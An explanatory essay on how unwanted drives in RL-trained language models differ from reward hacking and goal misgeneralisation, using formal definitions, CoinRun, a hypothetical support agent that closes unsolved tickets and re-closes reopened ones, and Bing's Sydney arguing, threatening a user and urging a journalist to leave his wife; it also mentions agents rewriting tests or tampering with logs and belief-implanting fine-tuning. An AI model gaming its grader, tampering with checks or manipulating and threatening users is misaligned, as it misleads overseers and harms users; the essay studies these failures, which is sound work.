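# How unwanted drives differ from reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

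## What happens when training by reward produces behaviour nobody wanted?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. AI companies use it to turn language models, which are programs that generate text, into assistants that answer questions, write software and do office work. Sometimes the finished system does things nobody wanted, and researchers have several names for what went wrong. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring while failing to do what the developers wanted. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but no longer does in new conditions. An unwanted drive is a coherent push towards some outcome. Nobody built the push into the system on purpose, and it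 has undesired consequences.

People use these terms loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking. This loose usage causes problems when an engineer has to repair a system, because correcting the score does not fix a failure in which the score was already right.

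### From raw text to a trained agent

A model here is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model. The first round usually trains it on questions paired with good answers, after which it replies that the capital is Paris.

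Reinforcement learning normally comes later still. Its central term is the policy, a function that gives, for each state the system may find itself in, a probability for each action it could take. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At the start the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, switching the heater on in a cold room brings in more reward, and the policy settles on something like "on below 70, off above". In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

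$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression contains the score and nothing about why anyone wanted a warm room.

With a language model, the prompt is the state, a whole response is the action, and the model is the policy. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting too far from the model that training started with, although many dropped this penalty for the long training runs that produced recent reasoning models. An agent is a language model that takes many steps in a row using tools such as a ticket system, a calendar or a code editor.

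### Where the reward comes from

Something has to work out the score, and "grader" is a convenient word for whatever does. People could do it by hand, but a training run needs far more scores than anyone can afford to buy from people, which is the reason that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives for using a second model instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at pairs of responses and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each response a number $r$ such that the probability of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is

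$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

So a two-point lead means a predicted chance of about 88% that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and equal scores mean a 50% chance. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, on about 10,000 examples of good answers. It then trained the reward model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

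The grader can also be another language model or a short program. For a task like writing a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, Lambert describes a grader that runs the function on 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 if the results are 0, 1 and 55. This check takes little compute and is objective, but a function that only looked up those three answers would also earn the reward.

Such behaviour reflects a gap between the proxy reward, which is the score used in training, and the intended objective, which is what the developers want. Wang and colleagues write the proxy as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ and the objective as $r^{*}(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, and call a reward misspecified when $\tilde{r}$ fails to keep the order in which $r^{*}$ ranks outputs. Scoring every response ten points too high does no harm because the order stays the same, but scoring a bluff above an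 honest answer trains the policy to bluff. Ties can also cause problems. If a grader gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark, the policy is free to produce whichever is easier.

The mismatch can come from a reasonable choice of measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour, describes a household robot whose owner wants everything put back where it belongs. If the robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, it may learn to hide things under tables and in the wrong cupboards.

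In ordinary training nobody can observe $r^{*}$ directly, so researchers who study the gap between it and the proxy build a stand-in for it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges and a smaller reward model learns to imitate it and serves as the proxy. The experimenter can then plot both scores during training. According to Lambert, the proxy score in this kind of training typically keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then falls. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model's proxy score improves on new examples too, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of $r^{*}$.

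### New conditions, and ways of looking inside

Besides a faulty score, unwanted behaviour can come from situations that training didn't cover. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and the ones it now encounters. Lambert reports a controlled example by Chu and colleagues (2025), in which models learned to follow routes through city streets from instructions that used absolute directions, such as north and east. The test used left and right instead. Fine-tuning on example answers cut per-step accuracy on that test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 80.8% to 91.8%. In Lambert's interpretation, the fine-tuned model had become a lookup table that matched phrases to compass directions. A shift therefore doesn't always ruin a model's performance, and its effect depends largely on which of the rules that fit its training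 the model learned.

Researchers have a few ways to find out which rule that was. One is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at different points in training. Developers keep them for practical reasons, such as choosing the copy that does best on held-out tests, but researchers can also give the same problem to copies from different months to see when a behaviour appeared.

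Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When asked for a short poem about a goldfish, for example, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote several paragraphs about bowls, fins and rhyme schemes before the poem. Such text may not be a reliable record of the model's motives. Wang and colleagues point out that a grader that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as careful deduction, so this kind of training does little to discourage invented reasoning.

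Researchers can also change what a model believes and study the effects. Synthetic document fine-tuning does this by training the model on invented documents that take a claim for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model proposes types of document that world might contain (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which kept the model from constantly bringing up the claim, and trained on the mixture much as in pretraining.

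One model learned in this way that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. "Belief" here is shorthand for a testable pattern. The wrong temperature should appear in code for a smart oven and in an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and the model should keep to it when a second model argues for the correct temperature. Models trained on false but conceivable claims mostly kept to them under such pressure, whereas models that had only been given the claim in their prompt often abandoned it. Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge were less robust. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

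The method has since become a routine tool. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each fact in its standard models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the method to instil a habit of writing a particular marker, with documents about a fictional setting where the habit is fitting. For each key fact, its recipe uses 75 document types with 40 ideas each, or 3,000 ideas in total, and up to ten documents per idea.

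### One closed ticket, three histories

Suppose a software company puts a language-model agent in charge of its support inbox. A customer writes that her nightly export is missing some rows. The agent suggests a change of settings and closes the ticket before the next export has run. When it runs, the rows are still missing, so the ticket should have stayed open. The company's log shows only the agent's reply and the change of status, and quite different training histories could have produced them.

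In the closure-count history, the company trained the agent with a grader that gave one point for every closed ticket and could not check whether the problem was solved. Early in training, the agent closed some tickets after real work and others after a single speculative reply. Both earned one point, but the real work took ten steps and the reply took one. Closing tickets early therefore earned more points in a fixed-length shift, and training made it more likely. A closed but unsolved ticket gets 1 under the proxy reward and would get 0 under the intended objective. This is reward hacking, similar to the example of the robot with the tidy-looking floor.

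In the quick-ticket history, the reward was sound. The grader rewarded the agent only for solved problems, and it checked with the customer a week later. But the training tickets were password resets and changes of address, which one good reply can settle, and every ticket the agent closed in training had been solved. "Get the customer's problem solved" and "get tickets closed" therefore earned the same reward on every ticket, and the agent happened to learn "get tickets closed". Missing rows take days to track down, and on a problem like that the two goals call for different actions. This is goal misgeneralisation, and an engineer would find no fault in the grader, because it would have given no reward for Monday's closure if such a ticket had come up in training.

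In the closing-everywhere history, the agent has an unwanted drive that affects more than its work on tickets. When it manages calendars, it sets a meeting time before two of the guests have replied. When it helps with code review, where programmers check one another's changes before they go live, it marks objections as resolved when nobody has dealt with them. If a colleague reopens a ticket or a review, the agent closes it again.

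Monday's log fits all three. A policy assigns probabilities to actions in every state, and a single act is one draw from it in one state, so policies that differ almost everywhere else can all favour closing this ticket. The chain of thought may not help much either, since a line such as "fix suggested, closing the ticket" would look natural in any of them. The repeated re-closing is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the grader rewards each closure, a reopened ticket is a chance to earn the reward again, so an agent with no interest in calendars or code reviews could still keep re-closing tickets in the inbox.

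The closing-everywhere agent could also have started out as either of the others. Reinforcement learning changes parameters that the model uses for all its work, and its effects spread. Lambert notes that gains on the training questions carry over to new questions and to some domains that the model never saw in training. Developers rely on this to spread skill at mathematics, but a habit might spread in the same way. Thousands of rewarded early closures could strengthen "close this sort of ticket early" or something broader, such as "bring whatever is open to an end", which would have earned the same points. The quick-ticket agent could have changed just as easily, since "get tickets closed" and "get things closed" led to the same behaviour in an inbox that held only tickets. By the time the agent is resolving other people's code reviews, its behaviour may no longer show which route it took.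 To find out, the company would have to go back to the old grader and training tickets, or to a checkpoint from before the habit spread.

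## How do reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation differ?

The main difference between reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation is that a hack scores well under the training reward, but the behaviour of an agent with a misgeneralised goal would not. Recovering the support agent's old grader would therefore help to show what went wrong, because we could see how it scores Monday's closure. Both terms have more exact definitions, and they are harder to tell apart when a system does something its grader cannot score.

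### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from pairs of policies. Let $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ be the total proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average, and $J_{r^*}(\pi)$ the same total under the reward that the developers really want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi) < J_{\tilde r}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{r^*}(\pi) > J_{r^*}(\pi').$$

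A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected intended reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, so raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected intended reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. This proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, but not the kitchen, is safe. To raise its score, the robot has to clean at least one more of the rewarded rooms, and the most it can give up in exchange is the kitchen, so the owner never ends up worse off.

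Giving the same reward for every room can also be safe. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so a proxy that counts rooms does no harm. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together (2.5), and the proxy wrongly ranks those two rooms above the kitchen.

The safe proxies are safe only because this robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can instead clean each room with some probability, the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable, because the robot can clean the kitchen much less often in exchange for cleaning the other rooms slightly more often. For example, a robot that cleans every room half the time earns 1.0 under the proxy and 1.5 by the owner's values. If it switches to cleaning the attic and bedroom each 60% of the time and the kitchen 10% of the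 time, the proxy reward rises to 1.2 but the owner's value falls to 1.3.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. Either it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum,

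$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these visit counts. Take the directions of the proxy and the intended reward, ignore any part of them that no change of policy can affect, and scale them to vectors $u$ and $w$ of length 1. A small step in the direction $u - w$ changes the proxy reward in proportion to $1 - u \cdot w$, and the intended reward in proportion to $u \cdot w - 1$. Unless the two directions are identical, the first number is positive and the second is negative. So whenever the set of policies leaves room for a small step in any direction, some step is a hack.

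Such steps remain possible even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. For a finite list of policies, by contrast, any intended reward has some unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from that reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. A language model outputs probabilities, so it is closer to the robot that randomises.

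A hackable proxy need not lead to a hack, which makes this result less alarming. The definition counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, including pairs that would never arise in training. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, but a policy that did would still count against the dishwashing reward. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built flawed proxies by hand and saw reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

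Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the intended reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the best policy under it does worse on the intended reward than a chosen reference policy. Suppose the reference is the robot that cleans each room half the time, which is worth 1.5 to its owner. The proxy that ignores only the kitchen is not hackable, because training on it leads to a clean attic and bedroom, worth at least 2. The attic-only proxy is hackable, because training on it may leave the owner with 1. This definition is probably closer to what engineers mean when they complain that a reward got hacked.

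### Flaws in the reward and gaps in the environment

Skalse's definition compares reward functions in a fixed environment. In practice, an agent can also collect undeserved reward because the environment allows behaviour nobody thought to rule out. Dharna and colleagues sort their stories of reward hacking by whether the flaw is in the reward or the environment.

A well-known example of a flawed reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers trained an agent on the in-game score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. In the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of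 which have shields that grow back. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

In another StarCraft II experiment, the agents exploited a gap in the environment by learning to run out of the zone where the software let them control their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they watched the agents play.

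Engineers usually repair a flawed reward by changing what the agent gets rewarded for, and a gap in the environment by fixing the bug or enforcing the missing rule. But Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. The label depends partly on which repair the engineers chose. The StarCraft researchers, for example, changed what happened at the edge of the zone. If they had instead added a penalty for leaving it, the collection would have listed the same behaviour as a flawed reward.

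*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* draws a related distinction mathematically, for agents that train or plan in a simulation. It keeps the reward fixed and compares the simulation's rules with those of the real world. The simulation is exploitable if some change of policy raises the expected reward in the simulation but lowers it in reality. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. It learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game. A reward for surviving can be sensible and still reinforce this behaviour.

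Language-model agents can also hack their reward by exploiting the environment, for example by rewriting the tests that check their code or tampering with the logs. Wang and colleagues put these exploits in a separate class. In all these cases, whether the fault lies in the reward or the environment, the agent earns reward in training for something nobody wanted.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

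An agent can also go wrong without any such fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that trains on a reward $R$ and then moves to conditions that differ from training. Its goal has misgeneralised if it still acts capably but now gets little reward because it appears to be optimising a different reward, $R'$. They assume that $R$ is what the developers want, so the proxy and the intended objective are the same.

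The word "capably" excludes agents that break down under the new conditions. To make it precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through its environment. The path comes either from something pursuing a reward or from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of the reward-pursuing explanation was 0.9999 for a path leading straight to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. It was also 0.9999 for a path to the goal's new position, so the comparison can't distinguish a right goal from a wrong one, and a wrong goal has to be identified from the low reward. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in most experiments researchers judge capability by watching what the agent does.

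*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation in a way that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. In a new setting, the system must still be capable of the intended task, but its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. The paper provisionally takes "capable" to mean that a little tuning would get the system to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

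In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that takes a wrong order. The agent steered skilfully round the obstacles and followed this bot too, collecting one penalty after another, even though it could observe its recent rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and lowered its score much less.

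The sphere agent never received a reward for following anyone. Its feedback was correct, but it fitted both "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the bot". Shah and colleagues explain the contrast with reward hacking using three objectives: the one the designers wish for, the one they write down as the score, and the one the system's behaviour reveals. Reward hacking comes from a gap between the wish and the score, which many researchers call outer misalignment, while goal misgeneralisation comes from a gap between the score and the behaviour, or inner misalignment.

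### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation is an old experiment in which a small neural network played a simple platform game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin.

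Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated game levels, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. The agent became good at getting there. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and ran the agent without further training. It still dealt competently with enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

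The agent's failure rate is easy to misread because a character that runs to the right will touch many coins by accident. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on the same number of levels and steps. This agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran past the coin without trying to reach it, and its 3.63-point advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

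On every training level, running to the right and getting the coin had led to the same reward, so training didn't favour one goal over the other. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, misgeneralisation became much rarer.

They also tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply to go right. They built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through, and in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The training method also used a "critic", a part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. One training run had therefore produced two different stand-ins for the coin, "go right" in the part that chooses actions and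 "be at the wall" in the part that predicts reward. The goal people attribute to such an agent is a summary of its behaviour, and other parts of the system may not match it.

The researchers designed these levels to make the agent fail, so the experiment shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in many of their examples, although nobody set up the sphere agent's training to make it fail.

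### Would the training reward have paid for it?

The CoastRunners boat and the CoinRun character both play skilfully and miss the point of the game, but their scores differ. The boat got more points than human players do, while a character that runs past the coin gets 0 on a level where it could have had 10. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems this way in a footnote. A badly specified reward produces unintended behaviour that scores highly, whereas a misgeneralised goal produces behaviour that scores poorly on the training reward.

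An unwanted behaviour is a reward hack if the training reward would have scored it at least as high as the behaviour the developers wanted. The closure-counting grader, for example, gave a speculative reply the same point as real work. If the reward would have scored the behaviour lower, and the system is still acting competently, the goal has misgeneralised.

The question easily separates the first two histories on Monday's ticket. In the closure-count history, the grader returns 1 when an engineer runs it on Monday's record. In the quick-ticket history, the grader relies on the customer's answer and returns 0 because the customer's rows are still missing. The agent wrote a fluent reply and operated the ticket system correctly, so it hasn't broken down. Under Shah's definition, the engineer would also need to check whether it could have found the missing rows if it had tried, because an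 agent that can't do database work at all has a capability problem.

The question is about a particular behaviour, not the overall quality of the reward. If Skalse's result applies here, the quick-ticket grader is almost certainly hackable too. A customer might say her problem is solved because she is tired of writing emails, and an agent that learned to wear customers down would be hacking the grader. That possibility doesn't change the diagnosis of Monday's closure, which the grader scored correctly. The engineer also can't infer the agent's motive from a yes, because an agent can benefit from a flaw without reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because it expects them to score well.

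### Rewards outside training

CoinRun is an easy case because its reward is a simple rule that works in any level. Touching the coin gives 10, wherever the coin is. Many other graders are harder to apply to new situations, and then we have to ask how the grader would have scored the behaviour.

Shah and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful questions. On harmless ones, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" earn the same reward, so this looked like goal misgeneralisation. However, OpenAI had told the labellers who compared answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. They might have preferred the shoplifting tips, in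 which case the training reward would have favoured them and the diagnosis would be wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers would have disagreed. Shah and colleagues did not settle the question.

A sceptic can go further and argue that the distinction depends on how we extend the reward beyond training, not on the system itself. Training applies the reward only to the inputs that come up. Many functions give the same scores on those inputs and different scores elsewhere, just as several goals fit the training levels of CoinRun. Anyone who says "the reward would have been 0" has picked one of these functions, and that choice decides whether the behaviour counts as a hack or a misgeneralised goal. The argument is especially strong when the score compares the model's output with something that exists only in the training data. In pretraining, for instance, if nobody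 has written the text, there is no next token to compare with the model's prediction, so it is unclear how to extend the score correctly.

But an engineer can often check by giving Monday's record to the grader. A company that trained a model usually has the grader as well as its past scores, whether the grader is a program, a saved reward model, a judge model with written instructions, or a set of guidelines for human labellers. Nobody then has to choose between possible extensions of the reward, because this grader would have scored the ticket if it had come up in training.

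In practice, the counterfactual is whether training on this episode would have made the behaviour more or less likely. In CoinRun, adding levels with randomly placed coins helped because the agent earned no reward for running past them. Adding tickets about missing rows to the closure-count training would have made that agent worse, because it would have earned another point for every early closure.

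A learned reward model will score any text, including text very unlike its training data. The score may be a terrible measure of quality, but the test still works. If the reward model scores nonsense highly, training on such inputs would have produced more nonsense, which is an ordinary case of reward hacking.

Human grading is harder to rerun. The company could hire new labellers, give them the old instructions and ask them to compare the shoplifting answer with a refusal. If nine out of ten preferred the shoplifting answer, there would be a strong case for calling it a hack. If they split evenly, as the developer's guess about InstructGPT suggests they might, training would have pushed the model in both directions, and neither "reward hacking" nor "goal misgeneralisation" would fit well.

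Some inputs have no grader, because a program that tests code needs tests for each task. Lambert's Fibonacci grader checks three known answers, so it can't grade a payroll program. Someone would have to write new tests, and one engineer's tests could easily pass code that another's would fail. The sceptic is right about these inputs, because the answer depends on a decision that nobody made during training.

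The sceptic's argument therefore limits where the distinction applies, but it doesn't make the distinction arbitrary where the original grader still works. In a single week, the support agent may do some work that the grader can score and some that it can't. The closure counter can score Monday's ticket, but not the meeting that the agent scheduled before two guests had replied, because it only counts closed tickets. The engineer could extend it to count confirmed meetings, but that would be a new grader, and its score wouldn't show what the agent had learned from the old one.

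## What makes a tendency a drive?

To treat the support agent's closed tickets, hasty meetings and resolved code reviews as one drive, we need a criterion based on what the agent does, not on what a grader would have scored. Steinhardt (2023), in *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*, defines a drive as a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its environment towards an outcome or set of outcomes. The drive is unwanted if nobody explicitly built it in and it has undesired consequences.

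Steinhardt illustrates the definition with a chatbot that makes up a fact. Making up the fact is only an unwanted behaviour, but if the chatbot also insists on it and works to convince a sceptical user, it has an unwanted drive. The false statement may be identical in both cases, so the difference only appears once the user objects. A chatbot with the drive answers each objection with a new argument for the same conclusion instead of letting the matter drop. Steinhardt cares more about drives than single behaviours because drives persist and may even resist attempts to intervene.

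He prefers "drive" to "goal" because behaviour can have a large effect without aiming at anything. His example is a bull in a china shop, which reliably breaks china without aiming to. He also thinks a badly specified goal is only one way an unwanted drive can arise. So the definition, like Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, does not specify what the system represents or wants.

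This freedom creates a problem, because almost any regular behaviour pushes towards some outcome. A program that leaks memory pushes the computer towards a crash, but few people would call that a drive. The word "coherent" has to exclude such cases, but Steinhardt gives no test for coherence. His insistent chatbot is clearly coherent, because it changes its arguments when the user blocks them. The bull illustrates the concept but is only a borderline case of it, because it doesn't adapt and breaks fewer plates if someone moves the shelves.

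A drive can also be present when a model's behaviour doesn't show it. In Steinhardt's example, GPT-4 has a drive to be helpful, but an opposing drive to avoid harm can counteract it, much as a person who is fasting is still hungry but doesn't eat. A single refusal therefore isn't evidence that the drive to help has gone.

### Where unwanted drives come from

Steinhardt treats reward hacking as one of two sources of unwanted drives, rather than as an alternative to drives. In one of his examples, from Pan and colleagues (2022), a neural network that had to optimise the speed of highway traffic blocked the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway moved fast but traffic as a whole got worse. In another, chatbots that learned from human ratings made up convincing details. Steinhardt allows that this may be a simple failure of robustness, but raters seem to prefer longer answers, which a model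 can produce by adding false details.

In each case the system needed a certain ability before the exploit could increase its reward. The traffic network had to be able to block a ramp, and a chatbot has to be able to fool its raters. Steinhardt therefore expects reward hacking to get worse as models become more capable, and he cites two studies from 2022 in which reward hacking tended to increase with scale and sometimes appeared suddenly.

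Not every exploit is a drive, though. A Fibonacci function that only looks up the three answers its grader checks earns its reward but does not push towards any further outcome. An agent that keeps re-closing tickets because each closure earns a point is closer to what Steinhardt means by a drive.

Steinhardt's other source of drives is the many sub-skills that a complex task requires. In a new situation, these may generalise or combine in unexpected ways, even if the reward has no flaw. For example, evolution encoded hunting as a drive in cats because it helped them survive and reproduce, and a domestic cat still hunts birds and mice when it is well fed. Steinhardt calls these drives "emergent", and a model can pursue one even when doing so doesn't improve its reward.

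### The Sydney conversations

Steinhardt takes all his examples of emergent drives from the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot's internal codename was Sydney.

*Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces a conversation that a Reddit user posted. The user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and the chatbot replied that the film would not come out until December 2022. Asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023, but when the user pointed out the contradiction, it changed the year to 2022. When he said his phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus. It finally gave him the choice of apologising, stopping arguing, or starting again "with a better attitude". Fortune (2023) also reported that the chatbot told testers who corrected the year to change their attitude.

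This fits the definition well, because the chatbot uses quite different arguments to pursue one outcome, the user's agreement that it is 2022. Steinhardt offers a more speculative explanation, that a useful drive to combat misinformation may have combined with examples of manipulation in the pretraining text. According to the chatbot's leaked instructions, which Willison also reproduces, its internal knowledge ends at some point in 2021. That could explain why the chatbot first got the year wrong, but it hardly explains why it kept insisting.

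In the second case, the chatbot threatened a student, Marvin von Hagen. He had persuaded it to print those instructions and had posted about them on Twitter. He then asked what it thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name, called him a potential threat and replied that its rules were more important. It added that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. Steinhardt suggests that an instruction not to reveal the rules generalised into a drive to stop anyone revealing them, and that the ability to make threats probably came from pretraining. The first suggestion has some support, because the leaked instructions describe the rules as "confidential and permanent" and the chatbot used the same phrase in its reply to von Hagen. However, von Hagen's question had already set the rules against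 his safety, so the chatbot only had to choose between them.

In the third case, the chatbot declared its love to the journalist Kevin Roose, who described the conversation in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). It told him that his wife didn't love him and tried to persuade him to leave her. Steinhardt is least sure about this case. He notes that Roose had asked the chatbot to tap into its "shadow self" and had given it many other prompts towards emotional vulnerability. These may have brought out an imitation of a human character learned in pretraining, which later fine-tuning or prompting may have amplified.

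The transcripts are observations, but the three accounts of how the behaviour arose are all conjecture, as Steinhardt signals with words like "might" and "probably", and other people guessed differently. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributed the behaviour to very long chats, of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also reported that the model at times reflected the tone of the user's requests. Both explanations fit Roose's two-hour conversation but fit von Hagen's poorly, because the reply he received opens with "this is Bing", a phrase that the leaked instructions allow only at the beginning of a conversation. A reflected tone also doesn't explain the argument about the date, in which the user stayed fairly polite. Willison wondered whether Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback and relied on written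 instructions, one of which asked for "entertaining and engaging" responses.

Microsoft soon limited conversations to six turns. This limit would cut short any tendency that builds up over a long conversation, whatever its cause, so the limit's effects wouldn't help much in choosing between the explanations.

The behaviour was also hard to bring out on purpose. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried other people's prompts and never got their results. He succeeded only when he followed up on von Hagen's tweet by asking the chatbot about him. Perhaps the drive needed a particular trigger, although Thompson also considered that Microsoft might be updating the system in the meantime. These conversations are good evidence that a chatbot can push coherently towards an outcome for a whole conversation, but because people shared them for their strangeness, they are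 a poor guide to how often this happens.

### One reply and many

Long conversations are expensive to study, and Steinhardt thought in 2023 that only the newest models could behave coherently for long enough to make it worthwhile. He therefore also looks at single replies to questions. He calls the regularities in them "emergent tendencies", to keep them apart from longer-term drives. (This is narrower than the everyday sense of "tendency", which covers any regularity in behaviour, drives included.)

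His examples come from Perez and colleagues (2022), who tested models of different sizes. A model trained to be helpful and harmless inferred its users' opinions and agreed with them. It also gave less accurate answers to users who claimed to have less education. Both tendencies appeared at around 10 billion parameters and increased with scale. A stated desire to persuade other agents and cooperate with them to achieve the model's goals appeared at smaller sizes, about 6 billion parameters in the language model and 1.5 billion in the reward model.

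A single reply stating a desire doesn't show that a model has a drive. Agreeing with the user would become a drive if, over a conversation, the model kept withdrawing correct answers or avoiding bad news to keep the user's approval.

One-step results don't show whether a tendency will last through a long conversation. Suppose a model stands by a false claim 90% of the time when a user objects once. If every turn were independent, it would stand by the claim through ten objections only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. But the turns aren't independent, because the model's earlier replies are part of the prompt for its next one. Nine paragraphs defending the claim may make a tenth more likely, but they could also give the user nine chances to expose a contradiction. Only a long conversation can show which effect is stronger. Whether the errors of large models follow any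 consistent pattern is a separate empirical question.

### Why varied training should limit drives

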